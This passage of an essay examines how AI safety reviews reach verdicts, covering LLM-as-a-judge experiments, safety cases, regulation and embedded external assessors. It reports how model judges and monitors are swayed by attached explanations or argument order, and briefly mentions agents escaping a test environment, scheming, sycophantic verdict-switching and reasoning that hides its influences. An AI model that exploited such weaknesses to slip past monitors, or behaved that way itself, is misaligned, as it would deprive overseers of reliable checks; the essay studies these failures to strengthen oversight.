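Five analyses take longer than one, and a separate person has to read the logs. If a company does this for every model, reviewers may start copying answers from the last form, the kind of ritual Tetlock and Mellers warn about. The third step takes much less work than the first two. Babcock and colleagues got their result with a short paragraph of instructions and a blank space for listing weaknesses. A company with little time could start with this step, although its failure with practicing lawyers is a reason not to rely on it alone.

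Criteria fixed in advance can also miss new dangers. Reviewers who prepared a form on biological weapons and ordinary hacking in the spring of 2026 might have left no place for a group of agents escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. A company could let reviewers add concerns after seeing the results, but this restores some of the freedom the form was meant to remove. A reviewer who wants to block a release can nearly always think of another concern, and one who wants to go ahead can say that an old criterion no longer applies. If the review also records the verdict that the original criteria would have given, readers can see how much depended on the change, though not who is right.

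The last drawback is false precision. Suppose the cutoff for adding safeguards is 1 percent and the reviewer can't tell whether the probability of danger is 0.5 percent or 3 percent. A single number would hide this doubt, but a range that includes the cutoff gives no verdict. The reviewer should compare the average probability with the cutoff, because the expected losses are proportional to the probabilities. If the two figures are equally plausible, the average is 1.75 percent and the company should add the safeguards. But a reviewer who wants to avoid them could decide that the lower figure is nine times as plausible as the higher one, which lowers the average to 0.75 percent.

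## When the reviewer is an AI model

AI companies test their models on far more conversations and computer tasks than people can read, so they have other models do some of the reading. Such a model, called a judge, receives material and instructions and returns a score, a label or a choice between two answers, often with an explanation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, includes judges that monitor AI agents' actions and check that they follow the rules.

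OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring all the model's actions and written reasoning, which would be hard without automation. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) write that leading developers commonly use smaller models as monitors because larger ones are slower and more expensive. If human reviewers see only the cases an AI judge has flagged, a bias in the judge can affect a safety review before any person forms an opinion.

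### How order works in a model

Most language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and each new word depends on everything before it. An AI reviewer's written explanation can therefore affect its score only if the model writes the explanation before the score. This restriction is looser for people, because someone who writes the verdict first may already have gone over the reasons in their head.

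Suppose a judge would clear a file 60 percent of the time if it answered immediately. When it explains first, 70 percent of its explanations are reassuring and 30 percent are worrying. It clears the file after 95 percent of the reassuring explanations and 10 percent of the worrying ones. Its chance of clearing the file is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70 percent. Explaining first makes this judge more lenient, which is an improvement only if the file deserves to pass. If the judge cleared the file equally often after either kind of explanation, the explanation would have no effect on the verdict.

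Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning before their answer, so a judge that puts the score at the top of its answer may have reasoned first anyway. A judge told to score and then explain also reads that instruction before it scores, so the demand for reasons could affect the score even though the reasons themselves come too late to do so.

### Explaining first or scoring first

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common template for judges, in which the judge reasons step by step and then gives a score. The evidence for this order is mixed. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested both orders on three small models, which judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each of 500 real-world claims.

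| Model | Correct, verdict first | Correct, justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Only the Llama row cleanly compares the two conditions. Qwen3 had its extended reasoning switched on, so it could reason before answering in both. LLaDA starts with blanks and fills them in any order, and it usually settled the verdict within the first few steps, whatever the instructions. But Llama's gain of 2.8 points could easily be chance, since a score of about 70 percent on 500 claims has a standard error of about 2 points.

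Devasier then made LLaDA write 90 percent of the justification before filling in the verdict, and its accuracy fell from 86.2 to 71.9 percent. The model often had the right verdict early on but lost it as mistakes accumulated in the justification. It had room for only about 48 words or parts of words, so a longer justification might have reduced accuracy less.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a result in favor of scoring first. The researchers used a judge model, OLMo2-32B, to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed better with those of human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation.

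*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared explaining first with not explaining at all. Most judges were less consistent without an explanation, meaning that the answer they preferred in a direct comparison was less often the one they had scored higher separately. On hard questions, the weaker Qwen3-30B became 52 percent less consistent, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake both times.

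Forcing an AI judge to answer immediately can also produce a verdict that mostly reflects which response came first. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines the shortcut of reading a judge's verdict from the first word it is likely to write. On 924 pairs of responses, the judge would not naturally have begun with a verdict. When the researchers forced it to do so and then swapped the order of the responses, its verdict switched to the other response 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when they let it write first. Judges that did begin with a verdict sometimes went on to argue for the opposite one, on up to 5.5 percent of pairs.

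A stricter procedure had a larger effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small AI judges pairs of summaries that had the same content in different words. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. After each judge chose a summary, the researchers swapped the labels, which gave the judge no good reason to change its choice.

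Judges that gave a verdict and then explained it changed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped (76 to 82 percent), although that prompt still asked for the verdict first. In the third procedure, judges first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they couldn't change. They changed their verdict in only 5 to 22 percent of cases.

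The third procedure differed from the others in several ways, so the order of writing may not explain its better results. It also made judges much more likely to call a tie. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, so a judge that called every pair a tie would also have passed the test. Unlike a fingerprint examiner who works in stages, the judges could see the labels while they wrote their notes.

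Giving judges criteria without locked notes sometimes increased their bias toward padded summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points among judges with no criteria and by 9 to 14 points among those with criteria. With locked notes, the shift was at most 2 points. A completeness criterion may make it easier to justify choosing the longer summary, much as participants in the hiring studies found qualifications to justify the candidate they preferred.

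### Explanations that come with the answer

A judge's own reasons are only part of the problem, because a safety file usually contains an argument by people who want a particular verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such arguments affect 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and rated whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the explanation attached to it.

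| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 points less often on average when given an explanation, and ordinary explanations had as large an effect as ones that used persuasion techniques such as flattery or threats. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers. Cai and colleagues separated two possible causes and found that judges had clearly become more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

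The same model wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers here, so the presence of an explanation was no evidence that an answer was right. In other cases, it can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it comes with a good explanation.

Whether the shift matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a judge with these average rates checks 1,000 claims that a model is safe, of which 100 are false. Without explanations, it accepts 58 false claims and rejects 210 true ones. With ordinary justifications, it accepts 70 false claims and rejects 113 true ones. Its overall accuracy improves, but if accepting a false claim is 99 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the total harm rises by almost a fifth.

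The content of the explanations mattered. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when it came with vague text that could have fit any answer, and much more likely when the explanation was taken from a different question. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the problem, because persuasive explanations reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent even on a separate set of easy questions, 93 percent of which the judges answered correctly themselves.

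When six of the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, adding explanations to wrong answers still raised their ratings. Reasoning first also raised the average rating of wrong answers without explanations, from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two other instructions helped on average. When ten judges were told to be conservative about accepting answers, they rejected wrong answers 25 percent more often than with explanations alone. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised the rejection rate by 13 percent from the same baseline, which is only a few percentage points. This was a weak version of independent analysis, because the judges could already see the explanation and had no room to write down their own answer. A company could instead have one copy of a judge assess the test results without the developer's argument and another assess them with it, then look at where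 the verdicts differ.

Individual judges also differed widely from the average. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers included explanations. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. Howe and Carroll found a similar advantage for a stronger judge. When a small monitor saw only the final answer, it sometimes caught a model breaking its rules, but it approved the same answer after reading the model's reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 items.

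### Advocates and model judges

A safety judge could read arguments from both sides, as a court does. Suttle and Lillis tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (some were the same model with different reasoning settings) decided the cases. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if the arguments had made no difference.

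The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for the most consistent judges and 58 percent for the least consistent, a small model that performed about as well as chance. That model had also seemed hard to persuade, apparently because it could barely tell strong arguments from weak ones.

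A judge that reads only one side is much like a reviewer who reads the developer's argument first. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide cases without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite conclusion. In one version the judge saw the argument as part of a new question, and in the other it also saw its earlier verdict. The table shows how often four of the judges changed their verdicts.

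| Judge | Argument only | Argument and its own earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93% | 69% |

With an earlier verdict on record, all four Claude set-ups became much more likely to switch. Qwen3-32B and perhaps GPT-5.1 became less likely to, as people seem to when they have taken a public position. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase in switching to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire in training. The second version looked like a conversation in which the user disagreed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier verdict.

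These were hard cases without an agreed answer, and a judge that changes its verdict after a good argument may be working as it should. A verdict that depends on which argument came first is harder to defend. A company could run every file with the arguments in both orders and treat a reversal as a sign that the judge has no stable verdict on that file.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

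A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something else that affected the answer. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in which hints clearly influenced the answers of reasoning models, but the models seldom mentioned the hints. Similarly, the US federal judges in the experiment on the international appeal did not mention the defendant's character in their reasons.

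Devasier's experiments show that the reasoning can also influence the verdict, at least in one unusual model, LLaDA. When LLaDA had to write a justification around a wrong verdict, the justification supported that verdict 56 percent of the time, mostly through bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44 percent, it supported the right answer instead, rather like the court decisions that "won't write". Devasier then removed the verdicts and had the model decide again from these justifications. It was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent with justifications written by people.

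A model's verdict can also fail to match its reasoning. Suttle and Lillis asked their judges to name the winner on the last line, and occasionally the name seemed to contradict the reasoning above it. Good reasoning isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of human rights cases, and the quality of their reasoning was almost unrelated to whether their predictions matched the court's decisions.

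A company might ask a second model to check the first model's reasons, but the wording of the question matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations that models gave for denying requests. Three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations at 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the reasons were true, but these ratings were barely related to how faithful the explanations were. The judges also predicted whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stronger judges were much better at making this checkable prediction than at deciding whether a reason was true, but someone had to check the outcomes to learn which judges were strong.

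### Is "motivated" the right word?

Howe and Carroll use Kunda's idea of motivated reasoning to describe how some models reason. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because a model could accurately record reasoning that was slanted from the start. Training can lead models to write justifications for conduct that their instructions forbid.

The word "motivated" is harder to apply to the judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment. They became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and nothing suggests that they favored a particular conclusion, so "persuadable" describes them better. "Motivated" would fit better if a judge weighed the same evidence differently depending on whose model it was assessing. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favored output from their own family of models. This is a serious concern for any company whose models grade one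 another, though it may only reflect a preference for familiar writing.

A company can measure a model's slant without settling whether the model has anything like a wish, but the remedy may not be the same as for a human reviewer. Taking away a human reviewer's shares may weaken the wish for a launch, but a model has no shares, so the company would have to change the slant through the model's training, its instructions or the material it sees.

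### Models as test subjects

Models could make the experiments on review procedures much cheaper. A researcher could run the proposed launch-date experiment on one model thousands of times, and the model couldn't guess the experiment's purpose from earlier files because it wouldn't remember them.

However, thousands of runs of one model are not equivalent to thousands of reviewers. Suppose the effect of a launch date varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. With *m* models and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is √(τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mr*)). More runs per model shrink only the second term. If τ is 10 percentage points, an experiment with five models has a standard error of at least about 4.5 points, however many runs it includes. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, which would make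 even this figure too low.

Models also don't necessarily judge as people do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* compared three model judges with three human annotators on how comprehensive they found pieces of legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another far more than the humans did (0.41 compared with 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). A researcher who saw only the models' agreement might mistake it for accuracy.

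Models also have no careers to protect and no colleagues to face after delaying a launch, so they are poor substitutes for human reviewers in studies of those pressures. They would be more useful for testing the materials before an experiment on people, for instance to check whether a threshold is so vague that a competent writer can defend either verdict. If a company already uses a model as a judge, that model is the right test subject, because it is the reviewer the company relies on.

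## Whether reasons before the verdict can be required and checked

A company can start writing its reasons first whenever it likes. A government that wanted to require this would have to specify when the reasons are due. It could require them with no deadline, before the company releases the model, or before its reviewers form a verdict. Only the last requirement would put the experiments on writing order into practice.

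Suppose reviewers informally agree on March 3 that a model is safe enough, then spend two weeks writing a report to justify that verdict. The company publishes the report on March 20, the day before the launch. It has given its reasons before the release, but the reviewers reached their verdict before writing them. People outside the company can check that the report came out before the launch, but they can't tell from the dates whether the reviewers made up their minds before or after writing it.

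### What developers have to write

The European Union comes closest to requiring a full argument. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' large-scale risks. The European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send the justification on time.

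Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so. The Code partly regulates the order of reasons and verdict, since signatories must define what would make a risk acceptable before they reach an official verdict. Reviewers may still have made up their minds before the criteria were set.

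California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, and large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. But a company could summarize its results without explaining how it got from the scores to the verdict, which was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the companies' reports. The law also requires "a justification" when a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, but the developer has 30 days to publish it, so the reasons for changing a threshold can come after the change.

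New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releases that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The companies' own frameworks go further on timing. Under those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, senior people are supposed to have a written assessment or safety case before they decide. The frameworks are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own, but under SB 53 a large developer can face a penalty for breaking the framework it has published.

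| Rule | Reasons the developer must give | Deadline | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Why the model's risks are acceptable | When the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office, which since August 2026 has had powers to enforce the AI Act behind the Code |
| SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments and their results | The release | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
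| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The release, from 2027 | New York's attorney general, with higher penalties for repeated violations |
| Company frameworks | A risk assessment or safety case | Usually the company's decision | The company, and California where SB 53 applies |

None of these rules obliges reviewers to write their reasons before they form a verdict.

### How American courts treat an agency's reasons

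US federal agencies have had a general duty to give reasons since 1946. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that invites comments on a proposed rule must publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose with the final version. Courts can throw out a rule if the stated reasons are inadequate. Under a principle from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, they judge the agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the rule later with new ones.

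AI developers face nothing like this. In its original review of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, some of which appeared only after Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale. A court applying the *Chenery* principle could have sent such a verdict back to the company even though it was probably right, whereas Anthropic only had to correct the report.

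Even courts rarely object when an official decides first and finds reasons later. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered why Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross had said the Justice Department needed the data to protect voting rights, but internal records showed that he had wanted the question well before the department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to ask. The Court rejected his explanation because it was contrived, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials may properly take office with a policy in mind and have lawyers work out a legal basis for it.

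The challengers could make this argument only because they had obtained internal documents. Agencies can usually withhold their drafts under a privilege meant to let staff speak frankly with each other. The documents that would best show whether the reasons came before the verdict are therefore among the hardest to get.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases are the most complete existing practice of writing down reasons before a release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal use to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted them. Industries from car making to health care have since followed.

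A safety case consists mainly of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The claim might be that a model's filters will stop amateurs from getting help with a biological weapon. The evidence might be that 40 testers spent 500 hours looking for a reliable way around the filters and failed. The argument might be that the testers were at least as skilled as likely attackers and that the filters in the test cover every conversation in the real product. If the filters don't cover some conversations, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the argument fails even though the evidence is still true.

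A writer who goes straight from evidence to claim leaves out the argument connecting them, which is the step where wishful thinking is most likely to affect the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, which gave evidence but no argument for its claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

### The Nimrod and the "safe anyway" assumption

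A safety case can have all the right parts and still miss a fatal danger. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The defense company BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger that destroyed the aircraft: leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

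Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for more than 30 years. That assumption undermined the safety case and turned it into a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40 percent of the listed hazards were still open and about 30 percent were unclassified. In this extreme example, the verdict came before the reasons, since the aircraft was already in service and hardly anyone expected the safety case to ground it. Motivated reasoning may not have been the main cause, because Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, cost-cutting and poor supervision.

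In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that the format encourages this kind of failure. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She thought they should instead try to show how the system could cause harm. The experiments with debaters and law students, who came to believe in the sides they were randomly assigned, suggest that her worry is justified.

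Defenders of safety cases reply that the writers can record the counterarguments too. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a safety case includes "defeaters", or specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The writers must answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt. This resembles the exercise in which Babcock and colleagues had students list the weaknesses in their own case. It also resembles the two-sided documentation that made auditors less dismissive of unwelcome evidence.

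The method works only if the writers think of the right defeaters and somebody acts on them. The Nimrod kept flying even though its open hazards were already a list of unanswered doubts.

### Outsiders take apart a safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the work for three months and had little contact with the company. Bloomfield was one of them, so the review was partly a demonstration by the method's inventor.

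Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have some awareness of its own situation. Part of its reasoning was that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both capabilities.

The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. In both cases, access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed was enough to cause the damage, without any stealth.

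The examples weaken Google DeepMind's premise, though perhaps less than the reviewers thought. Both were accidents, and a company may be quicker to notice someone who does damage on purpose and wants to do more. Knight Capital's loss was also too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, which requires at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The reviewers had to supply this definition because the safety case had none.

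Barrett and colleagues also pointed out that the company did not say which future behavior would make its argument invalid, although its staff were working to give new models some of the abilities the argument assumed were missing. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but readers couldn't tell whether that meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the document in deciding to release the model, or whether it was only a research exercise. If nobody used it, the reasons in it can't have produced the verdict.

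The same review credited Google DeepMind with being unusually explicit about its argument and publishing its tests, without which nobody could have found these faults. People who set out to find faults may be biased toward finding them, but the reviewers let the company comment on a draft, which should have caught the most obvious mistakes.

### Cases written after the system is built

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up until the aircraft retires. They list the hazards, change the design to reduce them and record why. An engine is safe to use because of these decisions, not just because it hasn't failed in tests. The AI safety cases Feakins and colleagues surveyed are mostly attempts, at the end of development, to show that a finished model doesn't do dangerous things. They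 credit the people writing these cases with rigorous tests, but warn that such a document can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what everyone has already decided.

Starting earlier would help put the reasons before the verdict. A team that records in January which abilities would worry it, and in April why it changed the training data, has written down some of its reasons before it has a model it wants to release. But engineers understand why an engine part is strong better than anyone yet understands why a model behaves well. Developers also often can't say in advance which abilities training will produce, so AI reviews will probably have to rely more on testing the finished product than aviation reviews do.

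Another proposal is to have someone write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for decision-makers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defense ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't settle whether a risk case would reduce bias in an AI company. A risk case would at least give someone there the job of looking for the evidence that Leveson feared everyone would miss.

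### Drafts, seals and separate deciders

Companies could keep evidence of the order in which their reviewers worked, most simply a complete, time-stamped history of the draft. If the words "below the threshold" were in the file before the test results were, the verdict probably didn't come from the results. But people who write a similar report every few months usually start from the last one, so the old verdict would be in the file from the start, even if the writers were ready to delete it.

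Outsiders have already seen some internal drafts. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR read a draft of the review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions its argument depended on most, though METR could not publish the answers. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, it again used a draft internal review, along with Anthropic's responses to more than two dozen questions. Companies can evidently share such material, but a draft review is less useful than the report's full revision history for checking whether the reasons came before the verdict.

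Sealing a judgment makes it harder to tamper with. A reviewer writes "probability over the threshold: 20 percent", adds a long random password, and runs the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the text or find a different text that gives the same string. The reviewer sends the string to an outsider at the start and reveals the text at the end, and the outsider hashes the text again to check that the strings match. Without the password, the outsider could discover the judgment early by trying all 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, which would take less than a second.

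A reviewer could cheat by sealing both a high and a low estimate and revealing the convenient one, so the outsider should accept only one seal per person. Even then, the seal proves only that the text existed by a certain time, not that it was what the reviewer thought.

Sealing a first judgment also interferes with the procedure it is supposed to check, because the reviewer takes a position before writing any reasons. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who took a position first wrote simpler thoughts if they expected to have to justify themselves. The effect might be weaker if the sealed judgment is confidential and nobody will ask the reviewer to defend it. A company could test whether sealing makes reviewers argue less thoroughly by asking for sealed judgments on a random half of its files and comparing the two halves.

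Reviewers could instead seal their reasons by submitting a finished account of the evidence, without a verdict, before the meeting where anyone may propose one. This avoids forcing them to take a position, but doesn't reveal whether they already had one.

If a company collected sealed first judgments, it could count how often writing the reasons changed the verdict. Suppose no verdict changed in 30 reviews. If writing the reasons changed one verdict in ten on average, that result would have only about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. The company still wouldn't know whether its first judgments were always sound or its reviewers always wrote reasons to fit them. A company that releases six major models a year would also need five years to complete 30 reviews.

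It is easier to see whether the reasons came before the verdict when one group writes the reasons and another decides. The first group would write up the evidence for both answers without recommending either. The second, which had taken no part in the testing, would read the write-up and then record a verdict. An outsider could check when the deciders received the write-up and when they recorded the verdict. Arguing both sides would also keep the writers from coming to believe in an assigned side. The deciders could still have made up their minds beforehand, especially if they were the executives who had set the launch date.

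### Assessors inside the companies

Someone who works in the building can notice things that no document records, such as a manager talking about the launch as settled before testing ends. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors in, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but can't stop it from publishing.

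The ban on vetoes was new. METR's review of the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out five days after the announcement but under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

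OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming), Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes what happens inside them). The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

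| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring to follow | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
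| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, without payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and allows no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish some |

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but wrote that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. It will, however, be able to read OpenAI's safety case documents, and the full version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

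Under one of Apollo Research's terms, assessors can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal. This restriction would matter a great deal for checking whether the reasons came before the verdict, because an assessor would probably learn from conversation, more than from any file, that a team had made up its mind early.

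The announced subjects of these assessments are models, tests and monitoring. Nobody has announced a study of when reviewers reach their verdicts, but assessors with employee-like access could add one with little extra work by asking a few reviewers each week which way they were leaning.

Assessors may also have motives of their own. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI decides how much access it gets. An assessor in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, much as an auditor does with a client.

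### When the public can't see the evidence

METR's first report with its new access shows how much confidentiality can limit what a reviewer publishes. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

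The assessment concerned whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one of the conditions of its threshold for automated AI research. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the private version, whose central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

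An estimate that close to the threshold can't support a firm verdict. If it had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46 percent, before allowing for Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have reached its verdict honestly, and it had publicly admitted it was less confident than before. But readers of the public report couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold, and outsiders learned this only because METR had read the private report.

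A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to share the missing material, even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Confidentiality doesn't always remove this much. Earlier in the year, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The acceleration study may have been harder to publish because evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is what competitors would most like to know.

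Assessors disagree about what to do with the access they get. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) responds to this general approach, arguing that the companies' current claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell good evaluators from ones who are too friendly to the company.

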